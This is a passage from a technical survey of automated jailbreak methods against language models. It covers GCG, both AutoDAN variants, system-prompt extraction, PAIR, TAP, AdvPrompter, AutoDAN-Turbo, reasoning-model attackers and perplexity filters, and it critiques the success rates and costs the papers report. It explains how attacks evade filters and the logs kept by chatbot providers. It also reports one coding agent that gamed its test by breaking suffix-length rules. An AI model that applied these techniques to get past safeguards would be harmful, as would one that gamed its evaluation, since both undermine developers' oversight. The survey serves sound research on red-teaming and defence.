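The published pseudocode has a minus sign in front of the gradient in step 2, which would favour tokens that make the target less likely. The formula in the main text has the correct sign.

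The shortlist has to take both the attack term and the readability term into account. When Zhu and colleagues ranked tokens by gradient alone, the candidates were nearly all unreadable, which left few readable tokens for exact re-scoring. Removing the readability term from the shortlist raised the perplexity of the finished prompts above 100, and removing the attack term from either step reduced the success rate to almost zero. This helps explain why a version of GCG with a perplexity penalty (GCG-reg) doesn't produce fluent text. It applies the penalty only at the re-scoring stage, after the gradient ranking has discarded the readable tokens.

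The inner loop repeats because the gradient depends on the token currently in the position, so a different token gives a different shortlist. Zhu and colleagues argue that the loop must end because the vocabulary is finite and the current token always remains a candidate, so the best score never falls.

The conclusion that the loop ends is right, but the pseudocode does not quite support the argument for it. The pseudocode keeps the randomly drawn token, which may not be the top scorer, so the best score can fall from one round to the next. The loop still ends because a finite vocabulary has only so many tokens that can become new top scorers. However, the final token is not guaranteed to be the best one available. In practice, the procedure settles after about four rounds, regardless of the text's length or the target model.

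Because AutoDAN draws tokens at random, repeated runs also produce different suffixes. The search works from left to right, so it can't go back and change an early word. It also scores each token as if the prompt ended there, so a word that would help only as the start of a longer phrase doesn't get a higher score for that.

Each round of AutoDAN takes about as much computation as a round of GCG. GCG took 4.4 seconds per round on Vicuna-7B with an A100 GPU. AutoDAN was slightly faster when its suffix had 20 tokens and took about twice as long at 100 to 150 tokens, because the model had more text to process. Most runs on Vicuna reached their highest success rate within 50 tokens, or about 200 rounds. GCG takes less computation when the suffix has to work on many requests, because it can add the requests gradually. Zhu and colleagues did not try this with a suffix that grows from left to right.

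### Why adding the scores adapts to context

Some positions in a sentence allow many words and others allow only one, so a readable attack should influence the choice of word strongly in the first case and weakly in the second. Adding the attack term to the readability term does this without an extra rule. In the example below, each of three candidates receives the same bonus from the attack term in two different contexts.

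| | Log-probability in context | Bonus | Total | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open context, token A | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | 11% |
| Open context, token B | −3.1 | 1 | −2.1 | 26% |
| Open context, token C | −3.2 | 2 | −1.2 | 64% |
| Constrained context, token A | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 97% |
| Constrained context, token B | −5 | 1 | −4 | 2% |
| Constrained context, token C | −7 | 2 | −5 | 1% |

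In the open context, the bonuses reverse the order, and the token most useful for the attack becomes the most likely choice. In the constrained context, the order stays the same because token A is so far ahead. Zhu and colleagues show the same effect with real tokens. Adding the attack term replaced four of the five leading candidates where many continuations were plausible, but only one where few were.

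The weight limits this protection. With w at 100, a token gets a bonus of 1 for making the target response only about 1% more likely. Token C in the constrained context would overtake token A if it made the target a little over 7% more likely, even though the model gives C a probability of about one in a thousand. The text therefore stays readable only if single tokens have small effects on the target's probability, or if the shortlist has already removed the odd ones. Zhu and colleagues found that weights between 50 and 100 worked well on Vicuna, and that very large weights made the prompts unreadable.

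### Success rates before filtering

The main experiments used AdvBench. Zhu and colleagues generated each suffix using either one request or the first 25, tested it on 25 others, and averaged the results over five runs. They counted a reply as a success if it did not begin with a listed refusal phrase. The table gives success rates on the unseen requests without a filter.

| Model | Bare request | GCG, made on 1 | AutoDAN, made on 1 | GCG, made on 25 | AutoDAN, made on 25 |
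|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 44.0% | 77.6% | 96.4% | 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 28.0% | 57.6% | 69.3% | 96.0% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 84.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% | 100% | 95.5% |

With 25 training requests, GCG outperformed AutoDAN on all three models by 4 to 9 percentage points, because AutoDAN's prompts have to be readable. AutoDAN did better in this setting only when a perplexity filter blocked GCG's gibberish.

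When the suffix came from a single request, AutoDAN did much better on Vicuna and moderately better on Guanaco. The Pythia results are weak evidence about jailbreaking, because Pythia has had no safety training and mostly answers the requests even without a suffix.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that readable attacks generalise better from limited data. This is plausible, since a search confined to ordinary language has less room to exploit quirks of one request. GCG-reg, which adds a perplexity penalty to GCG, provides a weak test of the idea, because its suffixes were still far from fluent. The penalty raised GCG's success on unseen requests from 57.6% to 70.4% on Guanaco, slightly above AutoDAN, but lowered it from 44.0% to 34.4% on Vicuna. Suffixes made on Vicuna with AutoDAN also worked better on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than GCG's did, which is consistent with their conclusion.

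### The harder case of Llama 2

Llama-2-7B-Chat was much more resistant. Zhu and colleagues generated suffixes for one request at a time and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Attack | Request used to make the suffix | Unseen requests | Perplexity of suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 33.3% ± 57.7 | 11.7% ± 10.4 | about 338,000 |
| GCG-reg | 0% | 0% | about 16,700 |
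| AutoDAN, w = 70 | 8.3% ± 28.9 | 10.4% ± 6.2 | 197 |
| AutoDAN, w = 100 | 9.1% ± 21.7 | 11.3% ± 6.2 | 225 |
| AutoDAN, w = 150 | 30.8% ± 48.0 | 35.0% ± 15.8 | 769 |

At the default weight, AutoDAN did no better than GCG on unseen requests. Raising the weight to 150 tripled its success rate to 35.0%, compared with GCG's 11.7%, but also more than tripled the perplexity. The suffixes were much less readable than Vicuna suffixes, whose perplexity averaged 12. On this model, the search had trouble producing suffixes that were both readable and fairly effective.

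The spreads suggest that some of these averages rest on very few runs. Zhu and colleagues describe ten runs, one for each of ten requests. But if ± means a standard deviation, one success in three runs would give exactly 33.3 ± 57.7, and four in thirteen would match 30.8 ± 48.0. AutoDAN's lead on unseen requests is still large compared with the spread, so it probably reflects a real difference, though the size of that difference is uncertain.

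Unexpectedly, suffixes made using many requests did worse on Llama 2 than suffixes made using one. Zhu and colleagues thought a fault in their implementation might be responsible. They added that finding readable prompts that work on Llama 2 across many requests would expose a limitation of their method. The readable prompts that Liu and colleagues made with genetic AutoDAN partly fit this description, since they sometimes worked on new requests.

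### The strategies that emerged

Although the search uses no examples of jailbreaks, many of its suffixes look like ones that people write. Zhu and colleagues describe two main strategies. Some suffixes shift the domain by moving the request into a fictional world, another language or a piece of code. Others add detailed demands about the form of the answer, such as a particular layout or quotations. Zhu and colleagues link domain shifts to mismatched generalisation and detailed demands to competing objectives, the two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues had proposed. They present readable attacks as a way to learn why jailbreaks work.

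The recurrence of the same tricks is weaker evidence that they matter than it would be in an unguided search, because the readability term favours text the model rates as likely to follow a request. Vicuna was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, where role-play and formatting instructions are common, so some of these themes would probably appear even if they did nothing for the attack. One could check this by letting the model continue the same requests with the attack term switched off and counting how often each theme appears. The published evidence consists of selected examples, and its agreement with Wei and colleagues is partly a result of Zhu and colleagues using their categories to sort those examples.

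The full suffixes are also messier than their labels suggest. One that Zhu and colleagues list as role-play starts in a science-fiction city, then interrupts the scene with a reminder that encouraging illegal activity isn't allowed. A person writing a jailbreak would be unlikely to include that reminder, and it is unclear whether it helped the attack, hurt it or made no difference.

The theme a reader sees in a prompt may not be what influences the model. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, removed tokens from prompts one at a time and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A single token usually had far more influence than the rest, and it was often a punctuation mark. In a harmless sentence about a boy called Tom, given to a small model trained on children's stories, deleting the final full stop had about twice the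 effect of deleting "Tom". The experiment shows that a human reader can be wrong about which parts of a prompt matter, but it doesn't show that AutoDAN's themes have no influence, because it tested only ordinary prompts and gibberish versions optimised to have the same effect.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) gives more reason for caution. It describes unreadable prompts that affect a model in much the same way as readable ones, and concludes that models follow instructions differently from people. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) warns that a prompt found with gradients can translate into an innocent description while doing something else. That warning applies less directly to AutoDAN, because it concerns prompts made of continuous vectors, which someone must translate into words, whereas AutoDAN's suffix is the actual text that the model reads.

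Studies of models' internal activations suggest that jailbreaks work in different ways. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack types and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on attack types in their training data. On other types, their accuracy varied widely and was often worse than guessing. Findings about AutoDAN's suffixes may therefore not apply to other attacks.

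GCG seems to work differently from readable prompts. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports that GCG suffixes dominate the model's processing just before the reply begins, far more than hand-written jailbreaks do. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), the most successful suffixes moved the model's internal state furthest from a direction associated with refusal. Neither account refers to the suffix's meaning. Both are compatible with Wei and colleagues' causes, since a fictional setting could produce such a shift, but they don't establish how much the fiction contributes.

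Settling that would take experiments that change one readable feature and keep the rest of the prompt fixed, like Wei and colleagues' control experiments. In February 2026, *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* still described the causal effect of such features as unexplored, and proposed a method for estimating it. Without more evidence of this kind, AutoDAN's strategies are better treated as hypotheses about why jailbreaks work than as explanations.

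### Extracting system prompts

Changing the target response gives the algorithm a different task, since nothing in it is specific to harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues used it to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, which companies often want to keep private.

To test whether AutoDAN could extract system prompts, the researchers took system prompts from a public collection and put an instruction in front of each one telling the model never to share it. AutoDAN then wrote a complete user message, rather than adding to an existing request, with the first 16 tokens of the system prompt as its target. The researchers used 25 system prompts to generate the message and another 25 to test it. They counted an extraction as successful if the reply scored above 0.7 on ROUGE, a measure of overlapping wording.

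The messages succeeded 95.6% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 77.8% on Vicuna-13B, compared with 2.0% on both for a plain request for the previous instructions. This is good evidence that the search is general, because the same procedure worked on a new problem without being given an example or a strategy.

The task was probably easier than it appears from the figures. In the system prompts Zhu and colleagues print, the added instruction takes up roughly the first 16 tokens, so the target was apparently the same every time. The model still had to repeat the rest, which differed from case to case. The baseline was also a single phrase. A person trying a few wordings by hand might have done much better than 2%, since one of the messages the search found was little more than a polite request to repeat what had come before.

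### How the two AutoDANs compare

Genetic and gradient AutoDAN both aim for readable text and use the same kind of target response, but they have little else in common.

| | Genetic AutoDAN | Gradient AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A hand-written jailbreak | The request alone |
| Information from the model | Token probabilities and replies | Token probabilities and gradients |
| Source of readability | Edits that tend to preserve grammar | A term in the score |
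| What each step can change | Words and sentences throughout the prompt | The newest token |
| Typical product | A long template | A suffix, usually at its best within 50 tokens |

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran both AutoDAN methods on the same 50 AdvBench requests, which they chose to cover many topics with few duplicates. Their paper, *COLD-Attack*, presents a rival attack, but they had no obvious reason to favour either AutoDAN over the other.

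| | Vicuna, genetic | Vicuna, gradient | Llama 2, genetic | Llama 2, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success by refusal phrases | 98% | 90% | 60% | 92% |
| Success judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 84% | 66% | 68% |
| Perplexity | 15 | 33 | 102 | 152 |
| Minutes per request (V100 GPU) | 27 | 355 | 20 | 353 |

On Llama 2, gradient AutoDAN led the genetic method by 32 points when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but by only one request out of 50 when GPT-4 judged the replies. On Vicuna, the genetic method led by 8 points under both measures. Its prompts were also more predictable on both models, as one would expect of text derived from a human-written prompt.

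The methods differ most in speed. The genetic method was about 13 times as fast on Vicuna and 18 times as fast on Llama 2. These figures exclude the work of writing the seed, but an attacker who can copy one from the internet can skip that work.

Guo and colleagues' measurements give only mixed support to Zhu and colleagues' expectation that the gradient method would produce more varied prompts than the genetic method. On Vicuna, gradient AutoDAN's prompts had a higher share of distinct word sequences, at 0.48 against 0.12, but on Llama 2 the genetic method's share was higher, at 0.79 against 0.43. The genetic method also had lower Self-BLEU scores, meaning its prompts repeated less of one another's wording, on every model where Guo and colleagues tested both methods.

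For an attacker who already had a good seed prompt for a model like Vicuna, the genetic method took less compute, was at least as effective, and didn't need gradients. Gradient AutoDAN is more useful when no seed exists. For example, a DAN prompt is not an obvious starting point for extracting a system prompt, so a person would have to write a new seed before a genetic search could begin.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a mixed method, Semi-AutoDAN, in which a person writes a short opening that assigns the model a character and the gradient search writes the rest. The generated text addressed the character by name, so the human-written opening can steer the search.

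## Later methods in which a language model writes the attack prompts

Both AutoDANs change a prompt in small steps and use the target model's token probabilities to decide which changes to keep. In another approach, which also appeared in October 2023, a second language model writes the whole prompt, and a program feeds the target's reply back to it so that it can write a better prompt. Language models write fluent text by default, so this approach needs no readability term or grammar-preserving edits. It also works through an ordinary chat window, because it needs only the target's replies.

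### PAIR and TAP

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model receives the harmful request and writes a candidate prompt, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer to decide whether it is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the program returns the prompt, answer and score to the attacker model, which assesses what to improve and writes another candidate. The attacker model works from the full history of attempts, while the target receives each candidate in a new conversation.

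Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel, with up to three attempts each, so a request used at most 90 queries (prompts sent to the target). The attacker was Mixtral and the judge was Llama Guard, an open safety classifier. On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. Successful attacks on these models took 10 to 33 queries on average, while GCG used about 256,000 per request. PAIR did poorly against models with more extensive safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat and none against Claude 2.1.

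Refinement seems to matter less in PAIR than the method's name suggests, and much of its success probably comes from trying many fresh drafts. Most successes came on the first or second attempt of an exchange, and very long exchanges could get stuck in a loop, so Chao and colleagues chose many short exchanges over a few long ones.

PAIR also uses some human-written material, since the attacker model's instructions include example prompts. It can work without these examples, although removing them lowered its success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 76%. Genetic AutoDAN, by contrast, has to start from a human-written prompt.

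Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a tree search called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt in the pool. An evaluator model discards variations that stray from the original request, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. The ten best prompts go on to the next round, and the search stops at a score of 10 or after ten rounds. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes TAP as beam search, a standard technique that repeatedly expands several candidates and keeps the best few.

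Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator and final judge.

| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

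These averages evidently include requests where the attack failed, since PAIR has a query count for Llama 2 despite never succeeding on it. Chao and colleagues counted only queries from successful attacks, so the two papers' query figures aren't comparable.

Using GPT-4 both to guide the search and to judge the result could inflate the success rates, because the search stops as soon as GPT-4 scores an answer as a 10, even if that score is wrong. However, Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled answers by hand and found qualitatively similar results.

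Branching accounts for most of TAP's advantage. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. With one variation per prompt instead of four, success fell to 48%, even with up to 40 repeats of the search to compensate. Without the off-topic check, success was 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. The check saves queries and stops off-topic prompts from filling the ten-prompt pool.

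### What the attacker loses without probabilities

Suppose a target refuses two prompts in the same words, but the probability of a compliant opening is 0.0001 for the first prompt and 0.01 for the second. Genetic AutoDAN would score them at about −9.2 and −4.6 and build on the second. PAIR's judge can't tell which prompt came closer because the refusals are identical. A refusal that gives a reason can help the attacker model revise its prompt, but a stock refusal gives it almost no guidance.

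Results on Llama 2, which usually refuses in stock phrases, partly fit this explanation. In HarmBench results that *AutoDAN-Turbo* reprints, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 9.3% each for PAIR and TAP. The gap was proportionally much smaller on the less resistant Vicuna-7B, where GCG succeeded on 65.5%, PAIR on 53.5% and TAP on 51.0%. But probabilities are useful only if the search can find prompts that raise them, and genetic AutoDAN, which also uses probabilities, succeeded on only 0.5% of requests to Llama 2 in the same benchmark. In Chao and colleagues' own test, GCG did slightly worse than PAIR on Llama 2.

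Because a judge scores the whole answer, the empty or off-topic replies that often follow GCG's compliant openings get low scores. The attack also runs directly on the closed model, so it doesn't depend on prompts transferring from another model.

### AdvPrompter: training a model to write suffixes

GCG and gradient AutoDAN must run a new search for every new suffix. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, instead trained a language model to write suffixes directly. They started with the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no chat training, and alternated two steps:

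1. For each training request, a search builds a suffix token by token. The model being trained proposes 48 next tokens for each unfinished suffix. The program scores them by the loss on the target response plus a penalty for unlikely text, and favours the best-scoring suffixes when it draws four to continue with.
2. The researchers fine-tune the model on the suffixes that the search found, so that it proposes better tokens in the next round.

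The search resembles gradient AutoDAN's, except that it takes candidates from the model's predictions instead of the gradient. It needs the target's probabilities but not its gradients, so the training is a gray-box attack. After training, the model writes a suffix in one or two seconds without querying the target.

Paulus and colleagues conclude that gradients aren't crucial for finding readable attacks. Their results support this, although the trained model has to make up for the missing gradients. Early in training, the search found worse suffixes than gradient AutoDAN, and it caught up only as the model improved. They also say the search evaluates 40 times fewer candidates per token, 48 instead of 2,048, but that figure is for a single unfinished suffix. They used four, which brings the count to 192, about 11 times fewer than 2,048.

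The paper's headline 800-fold speed-up excludes training, which took about 16 hours on two A100 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter target. The older methods needed a little over 20 minutes per suffix, so they could make 40 to 50 suffixes in that time. AdvPrompter therefore saves time mainly for someone who wants many suffixes, such as a developer testing a model.

The table shows success rates on unseen AdvBench requests, judged by whether the reply contained a refusal phrase. GCG and gradient AutoDAN used one suffix for all requests. In the "warm start" version, the researchers first trained the model on suffixes made against Vicuna-13B.

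| Method | Vicuna-7B, one try | Vicuna-7B, ten tries | Llama 2, one try | Llama 2, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 33.4% | 87.5% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| AdvPrompter, warm start | 35.6% | 85.6% | 12.5% | 46.1% |
| Gradient AutoDAN | 63.2% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| GCG | 36.7% | 82.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

On Vicuna, a single AdvPrompter suffix was about half as likely to work as one from gradient AutoDAN. When each method had ten tries, their success rates were similar, and AdvPrompter's extra tries took only seconds. On Llama 2, AdvPrompter did well only after the warm start, which suggests that good training examples were hard to find by search on a resistant model. A stricter GPT-4-based judge lowered all the methods' success rates by 10 to 15% without changing their order.

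According to *GASP* (2024), which presents a later suffix generator, AdvPrompter finds strong suffixes inefficiently because it searches token by token, as AutoDAN does.

### AutoDAN-Turbo: keeping what worked

PAIR and TAP start again with every request, so an approach that works on one request doesn't help with the next. AutoDAN-Turbo, which the group behind genetic AutoDAN released in October 2024, adds a memory to the same kind of loop:

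1. **Attempt.** An attacker model writes a prompt and the target replies.
2. **Scoring.** A scorer model rates how harmful the reply is.
3. **Summary.** The program takes two attempts, the second of which scored higher, and a summariser model compares them. It gives the difference a name and a short definition, and this becomes a "strategy".
4. **Storage.** The program saves the strategy in a library with an example and the size of the improvement. It files the entry under an embedding (a list of numbers representing a text's meaning) of the reply to the lower-scoring prompt.
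5. **Retrieval.** When the target gives a new reply, the program looks up strategies that followed similar replies and picks those with the largest improvements. Depending on the size of those improvements, it tells the attacker model to use a strategy, combine several or try something else.

Filing strategies under the target's replies provides some guidance that a score alone does not. Two refusals that both get the lowest score can lead to different strategies if they give different reasons.

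The method needs no human seed because the library can start empty. The attacker model first tries its own ideas, and any change that raises the score can become a strategy. Human ideas probably still enter indirectly, since the attacker model's training data likely includes people's discussions of jailbreaks. The summariser can be wrong about why a prompt did better, because two prompts usually differ in several ways. A wrong explanation matters little to an attacker if the strategy works again, but it makes the library a less reliable account of why models fail.

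*AutoDAN-Turbo* reports tests on HarmBench's 400 requests, with the benchmark's own classifier as the judge. With Llama-3-70B as attacker and summariser, the method's average success rate over eight target models was 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. The best alternative, which draws on eight human-written strategies, reached 33.1%. AutoDAN-Turbo's rate was 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo and 34.3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In a wider comparison with the smaller Gemma-7B as attacker, its rate on Claude 2.1 was 1.6%.

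The answers were less useful to an attacker than these rates imply. StrongREJECT grades how specific and useful a harmful answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, and AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25 over the same eight targets. Even if every failed attack scored zero, the successful ones would average only about 0.43.

Adding seven human-designed strategies from published papers raised the success rate from 88.5% to 93.4% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 34.3% to 39.4% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the automatic search had missed some useful ideas.

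In the final test, successful attacks took an average of 6.72 queries, compared with 52.56 for PAIR and 51.70 for TAP. These averages exclude the queries used to build the library. After a warm-up on 50 other requests, the program went through the 400 HarmBench requests five times, with up to 150 attempts per request in each pass. That allows up to 300,000 queries, though early stopping would have reduced the number. The comparison of success rates is fairer because the researchers gave the other methods the same total number of iterations.

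The final test also used the same 400 requests, so the library could already contain prompts that had worked on them. This overlap doesn't seem to explain much of the result, because success fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets. A library also transfers between models, so one attacker can build it and others can reuse it. The attacker model still matters. With a fixed library of 21 strategies built against Llama-2-7B-Chat, success on Llama-3-70B rose from 41.3% to 58.8% when Llama-3-70B wrote the prompts instead of Llama-2-7B.

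### AutoDAN-Reasoning: searching the library harder

AutoDAN-Turbo writes one prompt per turn from the strategies it retrieves, but a good strategy can still produce a poor prompt. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) keeps the existing strategy library and uses more computation on each turn, in one of two ways.

In best-of-N sampling, the attacker model writes N prompts from the same strategies. The program sends all of them to the target and keeps the one whose reply scores highest. If each prompt independently had a 10% chance of working, at least one of eight would work 57% of the time. The real benefit is smaller because prompts based on the same strategies tend to fail for the same reasons.

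Beam search looks for good combinations of strategies. It first tests W strategies separately, then combines each with every unused strategy in a larger pool and tests a prompt for each combination. The W best combinations go on to the next round, where each gains another strategy. TAP selects candidates in the same way, but it keeps the best prompts rather than the best sets of strategies.

The tests used HarmBench and its classifier again, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as both attacker and scorer.

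| Target | AutoDAN-Turbo | Best of 2 | Best of 8 | Beam search, W = 2 | Beam search, W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 71.0% | 79.4% | 68.1% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.9% | 72.4% | 82.0% | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 26.8% | 33.7% |

Liu and Xiao conclude that combining strategies matters most against strongly aligned models. The results for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, give this some support, since a beam of two did slightly better than the best of eight prompts. On the Llama models, the two methods performed similarly, and best-of-N was ahead at the smallest setting.

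However, beam search can send more prompts than Best of N when W equals N. Best of 8 sends eight prompts per turn. With a pool of ten strategies, for example, a beam of eight would send eight prompts in the first round and 72 in the second. Some of beam search's lead may come from making more attempts, and comparing success rates at equal numbers of queries would show how much.

### Reasoning models that run the whole attack

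In these methods, a program scores, stores and selects what the attacker model writes. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, removed most of that program. They gave a reasoning model a harmful goal and general instructions, then let it talk to a target model for ten turns. Unlike in PAIR, the target's context included the whole conversation, so the attacker could approach its goal gradually.

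Four attacker models each tried to get nine target models to comply with 70 harmful requests. Three judge models rated each reply from 0 to 5, and only the top score counted as success. The widely quoted "overall" success rate of 97.14%, which the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) repeats without explaining how it was calculated, means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target reached the top score. A single conversation is much less likely to succeed.

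The separate results for attackers and targets are more informative, though they also pool several pairings. DeepSeek-R1 drew a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, and Qwen3 235B on only 12.9%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target or switched from attacking to defending against the attack. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to at least one attacker on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.9%. When the researchers sent the requests directly, without an attacker's conversation, no target gave top-scoring answers to more than 4.3% of them.

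Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models can break the safeguards of earlier ones. Their experiment shows that some reasoning models can do this with little help. The experiment is weaker evidence of a trend, because it compares four attackers from about the same time and doesn't measure how success changes with capability. The attackers mostly used approaches suggested in their instructions, so the attack still depended partly on human ideas.

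The same survey also describes "investigator agents", which researchers train by reinforcement learning to write prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour. Some agents with only a billion parameters succeeded against much larger models.

### Comparing the families

| Method | What it needs from the target | Typical cost | Readable | Human-written material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients and probabilities | About 256,000 evaluations per request | No | None |
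| Gradient AutoDAN | Gradients and probabilities | About 2,000 evaluations per token | Mostly | None |
| Genetic AutoDAN | Probabilities and replies | About 12 minutes on one GPU | Yes | A jailbreak prompt as the seed |
| AdvPrompter | Probabilities during training | 16 hours of training, then seconds | Yes | None |
| PAIR and TAP | Replies | About 10 to 120 queries | Yes | Examples in the attacker's instructions |
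| AutoDAN-Turbo | Replies | About 7 queries per success, plus building the library | Yes | None required |

A search on an open model runs on the attacker's own hardware, where no chatbot provider can see it. Dozens of queries to a commercial chatbot cost far less, but the provider can log them and block the account. Fluent prompts are harder to filter. A perplexity filter stopped far fewer of PAIR's prompts than of GCG's.

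### Agents that design attack algorithms

Language models can also write the search algorithm instead of the prompt. *Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that received 33 published attack methods, their results and a program for testing new methods. The agents repeatedly proposed an algorithm, ran it and used the result to choose the next. The algorithms are white-box searches similar to GCG and aren't designed to produce readable text.

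The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests that the agent hadn't worked with, its best algorithm got 80% past the classifier, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. The second experiment tested prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document is meant to override the user's instructions. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 tasks against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist such attacks, while the best earlier method reached 82% after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models and on the different task of forcing a model to output random tokens, so the improvement wasn't specific to one target.

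Most of the progress came from recombining parts of published methods and tuning their settings, and the agents rarely produced a new idea. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better with access to earlier work. Its best loss on the random-token task was 0.12 when it started with the full collection and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. In one run, the agent stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the test, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. This lowered the loss on the training example but didn't help on new ones.

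## Perplexity as a filter and as a measure of attacks

Attackers want readable prompts mainly because gibberish is easy to screen out. The usual screen is a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model predicts poorly. Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both reported that their AutoDAN prompts passed such a filter and that most GCG prompts did not. In a later test, a different filter stopped every successful genetic AutoDAN prompt. These results disagree largely because each group computed perplexity differently.

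### What goes into a perplexity score

Liu and colleagues report an average perplexity of about 1,532 for GCG prompts made on Vicuna-7B, and Zhu and colleagues report 287,884. Both figures may well be correct, because the two groups measured perplexity differently. Liu and colleagues scored the jailbreak prompts with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Zhu and colleagues used Vicuna-13B and scored only the suffix, with the request as context. The two groups also ran GCG with different settings and so scored different suffixes.

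Perplexity can change a great deal depending on which text is scored. It is calculated from the average log-probability of the tokens, so predictable tokens lower it. If a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 287,884 follows a 15-token request with a perplexity of 30, the combined 35 tokens have a perplexity of about 5,700.

In a long prompt, the fluent part can hide the odd part almost completely. Take 500 tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 25 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000:

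exp( (500 · ln 20 + 25 · ln 10,000) / 525 ) ≈ 27

A perplexity of 27 is normal for ordinary prose. A filter can avoid this dilution by scoring short windows of text and keeping the highest score. A 10-token window inside the gibberish still scores 10,000.

Windows can be consecutive blocks, or a single window can slide along the text one token at a time. Blocks take less computation to score but can split a stretch of gibberish. If ten tokens of gibberish are split evenly between two ten-token blocks, each block's perplexity is only about 450, the geometric mean of 20 and 10,000. A sliding window will eventually cover exactly those ten tokens.

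A perplexity filter also needs a threshold, which the defender usually sets using a sample of benign prompts. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also flags more prompts from ordinary users. If the sample contains only tidy English instructions, the filter may flag far more code, slang or text in other languages than the defender expects.

Comparing perplexity scores from different papers can give the wrong ranking. On Vicuna-7B, the published averages are 46 for genetic AutoDAN and 12 for gradient AutoDAN, which makes the gradient method's prompts look more fluent. Guo and colleagues scored both methods the same way and found the opposite, with 15 for the genetic method and 33 for the gradient method.

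### The first filters

Researchers proposed perplexity filters within weeks of GCG's release. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, trained a classifier to detect attacks. According to *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025), the classifier detected suffix-based jailbreaks but was ineffective against human-written ones. That weakness is important for genetic AutoDAN, which starts from a human-written jailbreak.

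Jain and colleagues tested two simpler filters that used the target model itself to compute perplexity. One scored the whole prompt, and the other split it into blocks of 10 tokens and took the highest block score. They set each threshold at the highest score of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so these requests always passed. Across five open models, both filters stopped every GCG prompt, except that the whole-prompt filter missed 1% on ChatGLM-6B.

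The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues based the threshold on the least predictable AdvBench request, which probably contributed to these false positives. AdvBench requests are short and similar to one another, so the threshold is strict for the much more varied things people ask.

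Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject one query in ten. They suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further treatment, or to help identify malicious users.

They also gave the attacker a chance to respond. Their modified GCG minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − α) · loss on the target response + α · loss for high perplexity

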